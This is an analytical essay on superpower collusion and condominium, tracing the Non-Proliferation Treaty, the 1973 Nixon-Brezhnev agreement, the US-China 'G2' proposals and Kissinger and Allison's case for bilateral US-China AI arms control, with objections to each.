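H-Diplo/ISSF's *Forum 8* (2015) describes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as a bargain in which countries renounced nuclear weapons partly in return for a promise of credible progress towards disarmament. The concessions were substantial on paper, but the disarmament duty had no deadline, and the security resolution relied on the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto help. Several non-aligned states had asked the nuclear powers to promise never to use the bomb against members that had given it up, but the treaty included no such promise.

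India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its officials objected that five countries could keep and enlarge their arsenals while everyone else submitted to inspection. They came to call this division nuclear apartheid. Jaswant Singh, a senior adviser to the Indian prime minister, used the phrase in the title of a 1998 essay defending India's nuclear tests of that year. The inequality was real, and the concessions reduced it but did not remove it. The charge is less persuasive as a description of how the rule came about, because India was free to stay out.

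India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, showed how little the superpowers would do together about a country that stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Leopoldo Nuti, a historian, reports research by Balazs Szalontai in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017) showing that Moscow resented India's criticism of the treaty in the late 1960s because it might encourage West Germany to hold out too. By 1974 West Germany had signed and a nuclear India looked useful against China, so the Soviet Union did not criticise the test. The United States and other suppliers tightened export controls in response. From 1975 seven countries, including the Soviet Union and France, met in London to agree on conditions for selling nuclear equipment. The group was closer to a cartel than to joint rule, since buyers could still try to build their own equipment.

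France and China did not join the Non-Proliferation Treaty until 1992. The treaty recognised both as nuclear powers and placed few limits on their weapons, so their long refusal was largely political. France had said in 1968 that it would behave as though it had signed. China had denounced the treaty as a superpower plot.

Judged by the four questions, the treaty falls between bilateral arms control and a condominium. The two superpowers wrote the first version, a larger group changed it, and it bound the countries that joined. International inspectors checked compliance but could not punish anyone, so much of the pressure came from Washington and Moscow, which used threats and rewards to get their client states to join. Bell and colleagues (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the governments that the United States coerced or persuaded to give up nuclear programmes.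 South Korea and Taiwan relied on American protection, so they consented less freely than their signatures suggest.

### Non-proliferation as collusion

In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2015) use game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, to try to explain why rivals cooperated on nonproliferation. Earlier writers had described the regime either as a cartel that the superpowers imposed or as a grand bargain that other states accepted. Coe and Vaynman argue that each account is incomplete without the other. They prefer "collusion" to "cooperation" because the superpowers reached their understanding in private, sometimes disguised it, and put the burden on certain other states.

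The model has two superpowers and many other states. Most of the other states would rather go without the bomb in a world where few countries have it than have it in a world where every country does, so they gain from a nonproliferation regime if they can trust their neighbours to stay unarmed. A few "spoilers" would build the bomb whatever others did, and somebody has to coerce them. Each superpower gains by keeping the bomb from its enemies and also from its allies, which become harder to control once they have it. Acting together lets the superpowers share the burden of coercion. It also guards against one superpower restraining its clients while the other arms its own.

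The condition for collusion is easier to see in a simplified form, which is not Coe and Vaynman's own notation. Let *n* be the number of spoilers and *c* the cost of coercing each one, shared equally. Let *B* be what a superpower gains when the bomb stops spreading, and *A* what it gives up by not arming selected clients. Collusion pays for that superpower when

*B* − *A* > *nc*/2

and the same has to hold for its rival. If only three countries need coercing, the cost may be tolerable, but with thirty it almost certainly isn't. The number also depends on what other states expect. If they doubt that the superpowers will stop the spoilers, some that would have complied start their own programmes, *n* rises, and enforcement becomes too expensive. This is why coercion and voluntary compliance need each other.

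Coe and Vaynman also use their model to explain the treaty's timing. In the 1950s, they argue, each superpower still saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. After France became a difficult member of NATO and China broke with Moscow, the superpowers cared more about preventing further spread, and the treaty became possible.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory against the record of how the superpowers negotiated and enforced the treaty, and against a data set of how they reacted when states failed to join or comply. They report that the evidence supports the model's predictions. In a well-known case of the behaviour they describe, the Soviet Union told the United States in 1977 about an apparent nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. American satellites confirmed it, Western governments pressured South Africa, and the test did not take place.

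Nuti doubts this explanation of the treaty's origins. He thinks the Soviets worried mainly about Germany, and that the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other and both wanted a stable Europe. He sees non-proliferation as partly a result of that accommodation. He quotes a Soviet diplomat as saying that the treaty was directed against West Germany and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. Nuti also objects that both superpowers ignored some nuclear programmes when other priorities were more urgent. Hal Brands, another contributor to the forum, notes that the Carter administration temporarily set aside its objections to Pakistan's programme after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan valuable.

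These objections weaken the account of the superpowers' motives more than the account of how difficult coercion was. Whatever their reasons for cooperating, the superpowers could not have coerced dozens of determined governments at once. Coe and Vaynman's claim that the regime greatly reduced proliferation is less secure, because they infer it from their theory and nobody can observe how many countries would have armed without the treaty. Julia Macdonald, a third reviewer, asks whether China would share the Soviet interest in colluding with Washington. If a similar model applied to AI, the answer would depend heavily on how many governments and companies the United States and China had to coerce.

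### The agreement of 1973

On 22 June 1973 President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington. Brezhnev originally wanted the two countries to renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. Such a promise would have undermined NATO, which relied on American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, spent a year weakening the proposal. A British diplomat, Thomas Brimelow, secretly did much of the drafting, while most other allies learned of the talks late.

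In the final text, each side promised not to threaten or use force against the other side or a third country in ways that might endanger peace. The superpowers would "immediately enter into urgent consultations" if a dispute between them, or between either of them and another country, seemed to risk nuclear war. A separate article preserved both sides' obligations to their allies and the right of self-defence.

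The consultation clause alarmed Beijing because, if the Soviet Union and China came close to nuclear war, Washington and Moscow would consult each other without having to include China. Chinese leaders saw an attempt at joint domination. In August Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, told a Communist Party congress that the superpowers both colluded and competed, though he considered the competition lasting and the collusion temporary. The French government feared that the superpowers would spare their own territories and fight in Europe instead. Michel Jobert, the French foreign minister, spoke openly of condominium.

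The US-Soviet agreement did not, by its terms, create a condominium. Each government kept control of its own decisions, and the agreement placed duties only on the two governments, which had both consented to it. Nobody could enforce it. It went somewhat further than a hotline because it required them to consult each other about conflicts involving other countries.

War in the Middle East tested the June agreement within four months. In October 1973 the superpowers jointly sponsored a ceasefire resolution at the UN, but Israel and Egypt kept fighting. Brezhnev proposed that American and Soviet troops go to Egypt together to enforce the ceasefire, and warned that he might otherwise consider acting alone. A joint intervention would have been much closer to a condominium than anything in the agreement. Nixon's government refused and put American forces, including nuclear ones, on higher alert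 without consulting its NATO allies. Jobert told the French parliament that the superpowers had treated Europe as a "non-person". His complaint was justified, although the superpowers had left their allies out of a confrontation with each other rather than a plan to rule together.

Zhou's view of the relationship fits the record better than Jobert's. The superpowers could agree to deny other states the bomb, as long as those states accepted most of the restraint voluntarily and got something in return. More than thirty countries have explored building nuclear weapons and nine now have them, though alliances, expense and domestic politics also held many back. The superpowers did much less against determined outsiders. China, India, Israel and Pakistan all got the bomb during or after the Cold War's years of cooperation, and in several of these cases at least one superpower decided that other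 goals mattered more than stopping them.

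## The G2 proposal of 2005-2009, its collapse and its return

In the 2000s, China's economy was growing very fast, and some Americans began to see the country as the partner Washington should work with to manage world problems. In his 2005 book *The United States and the World Economy*, the American economist C. Fred Bergsten proposed that the two countries lead the world economy as a pair. The name "G2" imitates the G7 and G20, groups of large economies whose leaders meet regularly. Others soon extended Bergsten's idea to war, nuclear weapons and climate change.

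### Bergsten's economic plan

Bergsten (2008), in *A Partnership of Equals*, counted three economic superpowers: the United States, the European Union and China. He complained that China still behaved like a small country with little responsibility for the system. It held down the value of its currency, and its current account surplus had reached 11 to 12 percent of its economy. It also refused to open its markets further in the Doha Round of world trade negotiations. US complaints had achieved little, partly because too many Americans profited from China for any president to retaliate seriously.

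Bergsten proposed offering China a share in running the system. Chinese officials disliked joining institutions they had no part in designing, and he thought they might defend rules they had helped to write. The two governments would first agree between themselves, then usually work through existing bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Trade Organization (WTO). New problems such as climate change might need new worldwide organisations.

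He drew on a precedent from the late 1970s, when the United States was putting extra duties on scores of Brazilian products because Brazil subsidised its exports. No Brazilian government could give in to a direct attack on the subsidies. The two countries instead worked together on a subsidy code for the world trade system, which other countries still had to accept. Brazil used the code as a basis for phasing out its subsidies.

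Bergsten admitted that China would have to become the United States' main economic partner, "to some extent displacing Europe", and advised both governments never to say "G-2" in public. A critic on the website of the Rising Powers Initiative, an American research programme, called the proposal's premise "astounding" because China would supplant Western democracies.

Under this plan the United States and China would have formed an informal directorate. They would have decided what to propose, while the members of the IMF and WTO kept the power to adopt and enforce it. In *Two's Company*, a reply to critics, Bergsten (2009) denied that he wanted a "dominant condominium" and described the G2 as a caucus. He was right that the G2 would have had no formal power to impose its decisions. But he also wrote that there would be no progress on trade, climate or finance unless the two countries agreed,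 and other governments would have found it hard to reopen a bargain made under those conditions.

### Brzezinski's wider version

Zbigniew Brzezinski was President Carter's national security adviser when the United States and China opened diplomatic relations in 1979. At the thirtieth anniversary celebrations in Beijing in January 2009, and in a Financial Times article that month, he called for an informal G2 with a much longer agenda. The two presidents would meet regularly to discuss world affairs. His agenda included the financial crisis, climate change, the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea, UN peacekeeping, the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and tension between India and Pakistan.

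According to Brookings' *The United States and China* (2011), both proposals were based on the view that China was the most prominent rising power, the United States was the strongest established one, and only these two could supply the public goods the world needed. A public good is a benefit, such as financial stability, that countries enjoy whether or not they help pay for it.

Brzezinski proposed even less formal structure than Bergsten, since informal meetings between leaders bind nobody. But his agenda included other states' disputes, which brought its scope closer to that of a condominium. The French commentary *Sauver le monde ou sauver les meubles?* (2009) described the idea as a "partage du monde", a sharing-out of the world. In Germany, Klau warned in *G2 Instead of G20* (2009) that Europeans had to combine forces or end up on the margins. The proposal gained momentum after the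 G20 summit in London in April 2009, but Agence France-Presse's *G2 appeals to some but Beijing unlikely to back it* (2009) quoted analysts who doubted that China wanted the role.

### "The G-2 Mirage"

Elizabeth Economy and Adam Segal, both then at the Council on Foreign Relations, set out the main American objection in *The G-2 Mirage* (2009). They argued that Washington already understood how much China mattered, and that the two governments failed to cooperate because their interests, values and capabilities did not match, which grander meetings would not change. Formally upgrading the relationship, they thought, would raise expectations that neither side could meet and make the existing differences worse. They wanted the United States to first coordinate policies towards China with Japan, the EU and other allies.

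Bergsten answered that Beijing would see such a meeting as an attempt to surround it, and that the allies would refuse to take part. He pointed out that Economy and Segal ended by recommending a single high-level negotiation with China, which was close to the annual summits he wanted. The real disagreement was about what regular talks could do. Bergsten expected them to build trust and so make agreement possible, whereas Economy and Segal thought they could produce little until the two countries' interests were closer. The next eighteen months mostly went as Economy and Segal predicted.

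### The collapse, November 2009 to January 2011

During President Obama's visit to Beijing, he and President Hu Jintao issued a long statement on 17 November 2009. The Obama administration's *Joint Statement* (2009) covers subjects from stem cells and high-speed rail to nuclear disarmament. The two countries agreed that respecting each other's "core interests" was extremely important. They also said they would support better relations between India and Pakistan and work together for peace, stability and development in South Asia.

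India's foreign ministry objected at once, saying it could not envisage a role for any third country and saw no need for one. India has long insisted on dealing with Pakistan alone, and China was hardly neutral, having fought a border war with India in 1962 and armed Pakistan since. Rediff's *What Obama and Hu agreed upon in Beijing* (2009) reported "growing worry" in India about the closeness of the two powers. The passage placed no duty on India and created nothing to enforce, but it treated India's neighbourhood as a shared responsibility of the United States and China, which had not consulted India. Obama and Hu left South Asia out of their next joint statement, in January 2011. The Daily Signal, a conservative American news site, attributed the omission to India's complaint.

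On 18 November 2009 Premier Wen Jiabao told Obama that China did not agree with the idea of a G2. His reasons were that China was still a developing country with a huge population and a long way to go, that it followed an independent foreign policy and would not align itself with any country or bloc, and that all countries should decide the world's affairs, not just one or two. Wen had given European leaders a similar assurance in May. Though he rejected the G2 label, he left room for much of its substance by adding that cooperation between China and the United States could play a unique role.

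The UN climate conference in Copenhagen followed in December. Bergsten had called the climate negotiations a "compelling opportunity" to try out the G2, since the two countries were the largest polluters. But the two governments arrived in open disagreement. The Americans wanted outsiders to check whether China was keeping its promises, which the Chinese considered an intrusion on their sovereignty. On the last evening Obama walked into a meeting between Wen and the leaders of India, Brazil and South Africa, and the five settled the main points of the Copenhagen Accord. Countries would make voluntary pledges, with weak international review. European leaders were not in the room. Several developing countries then objected to the way a few governments had written the text, so the conference merely "took note" of it.

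Negotiating alongside other large developing countries had protected China from pressure to accept binding cuts. As half of a G2, it would have faced that pressure alone.

In January 2010 the Obama administration announced arms sales to Taiwan worth $6.4 billion. Beijing suspended military exchanges and threatened sanctions against the companies involved. Chinese officials thought Washington had broken its promise about core interests within three months of making it. American officials thought they had promised nothing about arms and had only restated existing Taiwan policy in the 2009 statement. At a regional meeting in Hanoi that July, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton declared an American interest in free navigation in the South China Sea, where China's claims overlap with those of Vietnam, the Philippines and others. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, took this as an attack and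 told the Southeast Asian ministers that China was a big country and theirs were small. By January 2011 Clinton was saying publicly that there was no G2.

### Why it failed

Bergsten's plan required more of China than of the United States. China would let its currency rise, open its markets and eventually limit its emissions. The United States would admit that its budget policy had helped to overvalue the dollar and would share leadership. For a country whose income per person was less than a tenth of America's, this could look like an invitation to make most of the sacrifices. TRT World's *Trump describes meeting with Xi as ‘G2’* likewise says that Beijing feared taking on global burdens before it was ready. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because China was far richer by March 2025, when Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister’s press conference showed Beijing is still reticent*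 still described it as hesitant about global leadership.

Chinese doctrine was also an obstacle. Communist leaders had promised since the 1970s never to seek hegemony, meaning domination over other countries, and Zhou Enlai had accused the United States and the Soviet Union of this kind of collusion. Taking the Soviet Union's place would have been awkward. Yet China has never given up its veto in the UN Security Council, which is a great-power privilege, so the doctrine better explains why Wen refused the label than why the two governments achieved so little together.

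Mistrust explains more of that. The disputes over Taiwan and the South China Sea came too late to cause Wen's refusal, but they helped to stop the two governments from building a quieter version of the same partnership. Objections from other countries had a smaller effect. India probably got a sentence removed, and European worries gave Beijing an easy chance to offer reassurance, but there is little sign that either government gave up a joint policy because outsiders disliked it.

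### Xi's formula and the climate announcement of 2014

Chinese officials kept looking for a relationship with the United States that would give China the status of a G2 member without the duties. In May 2012 Dai Bingguo, the senior official for foreign affairs, suggested a "C2" in which the two countries would coordinate but not rule the world. When Xi Jinping met Obama in California in June 2013, he proposed a "new type of major-power relations". Its main elements were no conflict or confrontation, mutual respect, and mutually beneficial cooperation.

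"Mutual respect" was the difficult part because Beijing took it to include respect for China's core interests, above all Taiwan. Some American officials took up the phrase in 2013 and then dropped it, partly because they feared it conceded too much in Asia. The phrase described how two powers should treat each other and gave them no authority over anyone else. China no longer reserves it for the United States. In March 2026 its foreign minister, Wang Yi, applied it to relations with Russia.

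The two countries achieved their best joint result on climate policy. In Beijing in November 2014, Obama announced that the United States would cut its emissions 26 to 28 percent below their 2005 level by 2025. Xi announced that China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030 and that non-fossil sources would supply about 20 percent of its energy by then. Each government chose a target that suited its own plans. China already wanted to burn less coal to reduce smog in its cities, and Obama could rely largely on regulations that did not need a vote in Congress.

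After the announcement, other governments could no longer excuse inaction by pointing to the two largest emitters, and more than 180 countries submitted their own plans around the time of the Paris conference in December 2015. The two presidents had also agreed on wording for a long-standing dispute in the UN negotiations over how much more rich countries should do than poor ones. They kept the traditional formula of "common but differentiated responsibilities" and added that these depended on different national circumstances. UN negotiators adopted the addition in Lima a month later, and it is in the Paris Agreement.

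Other countries also shaped the Paris Agreement. Small island states, with European support, won a reference to limiting warming to 1.5 degrees, a goal that Obama and Xi had not mentioned in 2014. The United States and China formally joined the agreement together in September 2016. They accounted for about 38 percent of the world's emissions under the treaty's count, which brought the agreement much closer to the 55 percent it needed to take effect. It took effect that November.

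On the four questions, the 2014 announcement was very different from a condominium. Each of the two governments decided for itself and made a political commitment that bound only itself. The other countries consented later to the Paris Agreement, which they had helped to write and which lets each country set its own target, with no penalties. These terms made consent easy to obtain but left the arrangement dependent on American politics, and the United States has since withdrawn twice.

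The episode also supports the explanation based on burdens, because Chinese leaders were willing to move first, in public and alongside an American president, when they had largely chosen the commitment themselves.

### Trump's G2 and Beijing's answers

On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi in Busan, South Korea, President Trump posted "THE G2 WILL BE CONVENING SHORTLY!" He used the term again two days later and said the meeting would lead to everlasting peace. In May 2026, during a visit to Beijing, he told Fox News that the two countries were very powerful and said "I call it the G-2", according to Bloomberg's *China’s Former US Envoy Says Beijing Rejects Trump’s ‘G-2’ Tag* (2026).

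Beijing's first official answer avoided the term "G2", neither accepting nor rejecting it. The day after the Busan meeting, an Indian news agency asked whether a new grouping was emerging. In the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on October 31, 2025* (2025), Guo replied that China and the United States could "jointly shoulder our responsibility as major countries" for the good of the whole world. He then said that China would always stand with fellow developing countries and practise "true multilateralism".

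Wang Yi was clearer in March 2026, when NBC asked him whether China would accept a G2 format. He replied that the planet has more than 190 countries and that China does not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press*, 2026). Business Standard's *China spurns G2 global co-governance, says world needs collective efforts* translates the rejected idea as "co-governance by major powers", which is close to a definition of condominium. Wang Yi instead proposed an "equal and orderly multipolar world", in which every country counts as an equal member and all follow the UN Charter. The state newspaper China Daily also reported his answer as a rejection, under the headline *China's FM rejects the idea of G2* (Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao, 2026).

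After Trump's visit in May, the ministry used its own label, a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". At the end of the month Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, said that one or two countries should not run the world and could not do so anyway.

### Joint rule, spheres of influence or flattery?

If Trump meant joint rule, the meetings should have produced decisions about other countries, but Busan produced a trade bargain. The United States reduced some tariffs, while China promised to buy soybeans and to keep supplying rare earths, a group of metals essential to electronics. When Reuters asked whether China's pause in its new export controls covered every country or only the United States, Guo referred the question to other officials. Third countries were left waiting to learn whether a deal they had no part in applied to them, but nobody had imposed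 a rule on them.

The May summit came somewhat closer. The White House said that China had agreed to help reopen the Strait of Hormuz, which the war with Iran had disrupted, and that both presidents wanted North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons. When reporters asked Beijing to confirm these claims, Guo answered the Hormuz question with a general appeal for talks and a ceasefire (*Regular Press Conference on May 15, 2026*) and said only that China's policy on Korea had not changed (*Regular Press Conference on May 18, 2026*). Asked about cooperation on AI, he spoke of what "all parties" should do. Beijing would have had little reason to be so vague if it meant to run such matters jointly with Washington.

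The case for spheres of influence rests on Trump's conduct elsewhere. His administration has pressed Latin American countries over their ties with China, and in May he said he did not want Taiwan to declare independence in the belief that the United States would back it. The remark added to allies' fears of abandonment, though he also said that American policy on Taiwan had not changed. But neither power has kept out of the other's region. China is still expanding its ties in Latin America, where Wang Yi complained of "old scripts from the 19th century", and it still protests against American arms sales to Taiwan.

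The evidence best supports reading Trump's use of "G2" as flattery, along with real recognition of China's rank. He called Xi "a tremendous leader of a very powerful country" while bargaining with him over tariffs and soybeans, and he attached no institution, agenda or powers to "G2". Jianlu Bi, a Beijing commentator interviewed by TRT World, took the term as a sign that Trump accepts China as an equal. The Chinese government had wanted that acknowledgement since at least 2013 and could welcome it without adopting the term.

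Some Chinese scholars would go further than their government. Wang (2026), in *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*, reports that Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist who advises Beijing, believes a G2 already exists in practice and wants to make it formal. A G2 does exist if the term means only that no large problem can be settled against the wishes of both Washington and Beijing. But neither the Busan nor the Beijing summit produced an example of joint rule.

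## Kissinger and Allison's case for bilateral AI arms control

In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison called on the American and Chinese presidents to discuss the dangers of AI in person. Kissinger died the following month. Allison, a Harvard political scientist, coined the term "Thucydides Trap" for the danger of war when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. Their case depends on how far the history of nuclear weapons applies to AI.

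### The argument

Kissinger and Allison did not number their steps, but the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI that develops without constraint could be catastrophic for the United States and the world, so governments must act before they know how large the danger is.
2. Only the United States and China have the talent, research institutes and computing capacity to train the most advanced models.
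3. The United States and the Soviet Union were deadly rivals, but as "duopolists" in nuclear weapons they still found interests in common, such as keeping the bomb from other states and from terrorists.
4. Plans that require leading states to give up sovereignty fail, because no great power has ever forgone a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival.
5. There is little time to agree on limits, because AI is spreading quickly and countries will soon build it into their defences.
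6. The two presidents should therefore talk to each other first and bring in other countries later.

Kissinger and Allison concede that AI differs from nuclear weapons in at least three ways. Private companies develop it, it is digital and so cannot be counted like warheads, and it advances too fast for negotiations that last decades.

### What they asked for

Kissinger and Allison wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to hold a long private conversation about AI in November 2023, when they were due in San Francisco for a summit of Pacific economies. Each would explain how he saw the risks, what his government was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then advise the two leaders, without formally representing their governments.

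The United States would set up a national commission of former leaders from business, Congress, the military and the intelligence agencies. The commission would propose mandatory rules, including stress tests for extreme risks before a company released a new model. National commissions in other countries would join the discussion. Formal negotiations would begin among countries with advanced AI programmes, with the aim of creating an international framework and an agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites.

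Kissinger had sketched part of this plan that spring. In The Economist's *A conversation with Henry Kissinger* (2023), he imagined the American president telling Xi that the two of them were the greatest dangers to peace. Each would appoint a small group of advisers with quick access to the other group, and the presidents would meet once or twice a year. They would take "baby steps towards arms control" by sharing some information about new capabilities. Kissinger thought a tacit understanding with Beijing would almost certainly lead some American allies to shift their positions. But he also hoped for a world order with rules that Europe, China and India could join, which is hard to reconcile with permanent joint rule by two powers.

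| | Talks between the two presidents | The later agency |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Each president, for his own country | The governments that negotiate it, starting with those that have advanced AI programmes |
| Who is bound? | Nobody | Presumably the states that join |
| Who enforces? | Nobody | Unclear; the IAEA can inspect but cannot punish |
| Did those bound consent? | Nobody is bound | Members would, though those who joined late might have had no part in writing the rules |

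The plan starts with dialogue and, if it succeeds, ends with a global institution. But the IAEA is an awkward model for treating countries equally. Its inspections are compulsory for Non-Proliferation Treaty members without nuclear weapons but voluntary for the five recognised nuclear powers. An AI agency that exempted the United States and China in the same way would be much closer to joint rule by the two countries. Kissinger and Allison do not say whether their agency would exempt them.

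Such an agency could also spread the technology. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, point out that the IAEA grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share nuclear materials and expertise for peaceful purposes, and that some of the technology and trained staff ended up in weapons programmes. Kissinger and Allison could answer that they want an agency to restrain dangerous uses, with no duty to share anything. But states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections partly in return for help with civilian nuclear energy, and countries without frontier AI would probably want a similar bargain.

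### How certain the danger has to be

After a week of discussions with former officials and technology leaders, Allison wrote in *The National Insecurity of AI* (2024) that no one knows how likely the extreme risks are or what to do about them. This uncertainty doesn't undermine the case for a presidential conversation, which would demand little of either country. An agreement to hold back valuable models would require much greater sacrifices and would need firmer evidence.

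### Two countries, many users

The claim that only two countries can train the most advanced models has held up fairly well. Niall Ferguson, the historian who wrote the foreword to Kissinger's last book, considers Mistral the only real AI company in Europe. He reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026) that Mistral's best model ranked 114th on a public leaderboard.

But a country or a criminal group can use a model without training it. Kissinger told The Economist that building a large language model cost a billion dollars, so there might be only ten in the world. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which it had reportedly trained for less than $6 million, though that figure probably leaves out much of the earlier research. Dodge and Hochberg note that Microsoft, Nvidia, Huawei and others added R1 to their services within days or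 weeks. Open-weight models have stayed close behind the best closed ones since then, so many private groups may be able to get a dangerous ability a few months after it first appears.

Kissinger and Allison could reply that this makes an agreement between the two countries more urgent. American and Chinese companies make most of the strongest models, so the two governments together could still stop the release of the next dangerous one. But they could not recall models that people have already downloaded. An agreement would therefore have to set limits before a dangerous ability appeared, based on the kind of predictions that developers have often got wrong.

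### Whether China wants a duopoly

Allison explains the superpowers' shared interest by ranking the outcomes each preferred. Each would have preferred to be the only country with nuclear weapons, then one of two, then one of a few. So each had reason to stop further countries from getting the bomb. Each also wanted the other to keep its weapons under tight control. When the United States developed electronic locks that stopped anyone from using a weapon without presidential authorisation, it had an interest in the Soviet Union having similar locks.

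China may not rank the outcomes this way. Beijing might prefer a world full of cheap Chinese models to a duopoly in which the United States holds most of the computing power. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China trains open models on the outputs of American ones and releases them in a way that damages American companies' business. If so, spreading the technology is part of how China competes. Kissinger and Allison's best answer is that Beijing's preferences could change as models become more dangerous, since a terrorist in China could use a Chinese open-weight model too. This shared risk gives the two governments a reason to discuss the danger, but it doesn't show that Beijing already accepts the bargain.

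American export controls make the bargain harder to offer. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, doubts that Washington can persuade Beijing to help build a non-proliferation system while enforcing controls that treat China as the country to keep out. The article distinguishes containment that denies a rival a strategic technology from containment that keeps the technology's dangers under control for everyone's sake, which requires China's help.

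The Cold War is a partial precedent for negotiating arms control while restricting exports. Western governments limited sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc while Washington and Moscow negotiated the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the Soviet Union already had its own bomb and did not need American parts to build more. China still wants the restricted chips, so it can reasonably ask why it should help protect an American lead. Washington might have to relax some controls in return for Chinese restraint, a trade Kissinger and Allison do not discuss.

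Dodge and Hochberg think a deal would be bad for the United States even if Beijing accepted one. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it, so China would catch up as the United States slowed down. Kissinger had heard this kind of objection. He told The Economist that opponents would expect the Chinese to get more information than they gave, and answered that the United States had to be strong enough to withstand failure. That is a good defence of talks, but a weaker defence of a limit on development, because an American lead might disappear before Washington discovered Chinese cheating.

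### Private companies

The Soviet and American governments owned their nuclear weapons and employed the people who knew most about them. In AI, companies make the main decisions and compete fiercely. Kissinger and Allison expect these companies to give too little weight to national interests, so they want national rules alongside talks with China.

Allison's later assessment makes that part of the plan look doubtful. He calls proposals to nationalise the leading American laboratories "sheer fantasy", and expects Washington to have no more success in limiting AI than it had with social media unless a major catastrophe occurs first. Ferguson writes that the federal government has chosen not to regulate AI. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that only asks some companies to submit powerful models for voluntary review 30 days before release.

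But the government can act forcefully. In the same month, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to treat its newest models as export-controlled. Dodge and Hochberg call the wording very vague and find it unclear whether the controls covered use of the models, but the company withdrew two of them, Mythos and Fable, from public release. This suggests that the United States could enforce a promise to Beijing, at least for a few large companies, though a sudden order is a poor substitute for a law that would outlast one president. Talks with China might also make domestic rules easier to pass, since Ferguson thinks less competition between the superpowers would reduce the pressure on American companies to behave ruthlessly.

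### What nobody can count

Nuclear treaties set limits on objects such as missile launchers, which satellites could photograph. Dodge and Hochberg argue that this "count-and-cap" method can't work for AI, because the same model can draft a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change that an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, wrote much of the section containing this argument. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, supports talks with China but makes a similar point in Arab News, writing that nuclear inspectors can draw a fairly clear line between civilian and military uses, while the same AI model can advance science and do great harm.

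Kissinger had once been more pessimistic. At MIT in 2019 he said that with AI "the other side's ignorance is one of your best weapons", according to MIT Technology Review's *AI arms control may not be possible, warns Henry Kissinger* (2019). Four years later he and Allison still thought that AI was hard to observe, but they wanted their American commission to propose rules requiring continuous assessment of the computing capacity needed to train the largest models. Chips and data centres are physical objects, so governments could try to limit those instead of the software. It is a separate question whether one government could verify another's figures.

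The first stage of the plan avoids the problem because it involves only an exchange of information, though even that can be difficult. Kissinger told The Economist that, while negotiating with Brezhnev, he began to describe weapons capabilities in front of the Soviet minister of production. The minister had such a fit that his colleagues took him out of the room, and he had another when they brought him back. The Americans later wondered whether Andrei Gromyko, then the foreign minister, knew what his country's weapons could do. Officials in Washington and Beijing may know even less about what is inside private laboratories.

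### Sovereignty and speed

Kissinger and Allison dismiss three proposals as repeats of nuclear-age failures: Elon Musk's call for a six-month pause, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body. They say all three would require leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. A global body with real power would require this, but a pause would not. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons from late 1958 until September 1961, and each remained free to start again.

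Their claim that no great power has forgone a threatening technology is also too strong. President Nixon gave up biological weapons in 1969, when Kissinger was his national security adviser, and a treaty banning them followed in 1972. But the United States still had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its biological programme, which supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about cheating.

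Kissinger and Allison say that AI is moving too quickly for long negotiations, and cite experts who expected machines to begin setting their own objectives within five years. Yet their own plan could take years, since it runs from a summit through expert groups and formal negotiations to a new agency. The IAEA opened twelve years after Hiroshima. Biden and Xi discussed AI when they met in November 2023, but according to Sullivan, it then took more than a year to negotiate a single sentence on human control of nuclear weapons. Kissinger and Allison could fairly reply that slow diplomacy is a reason to start early, and that talks can reduce some dangers before there is a treaty.

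Nobody has shown exactly when the opportunity for AI arms control ends. In 2026, China Books Review's *Before parity* again described a narrow window, but defined it as the time the United States has left to shape norms before China catches up. Because a window defined this way closes when China reaches parity, China has a reason to wait while Washington has a reason to hurry.

### Mutual vulnerability

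Much of nuclear arms control rested on mutual assured destruction, meaning that neither superpower could attack without suffering devastating retaliation. Kissinger told The Economist that "every adversary is 100 percent vulnerable" to modern weapons, including those that choose their own targets. But vulnerability restrains a government only if it expects retaliation, and whoever moves first with AI might gain an advantage.

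Kissinger wrote *War and Peace in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research chief. They suggest that anyone who obtained superintelligence, meaning AI more intelligent than people, might first try to stop others from getting it. If leaders believed that only coming first mattered, they would put speed and secrecy ahead of safety.

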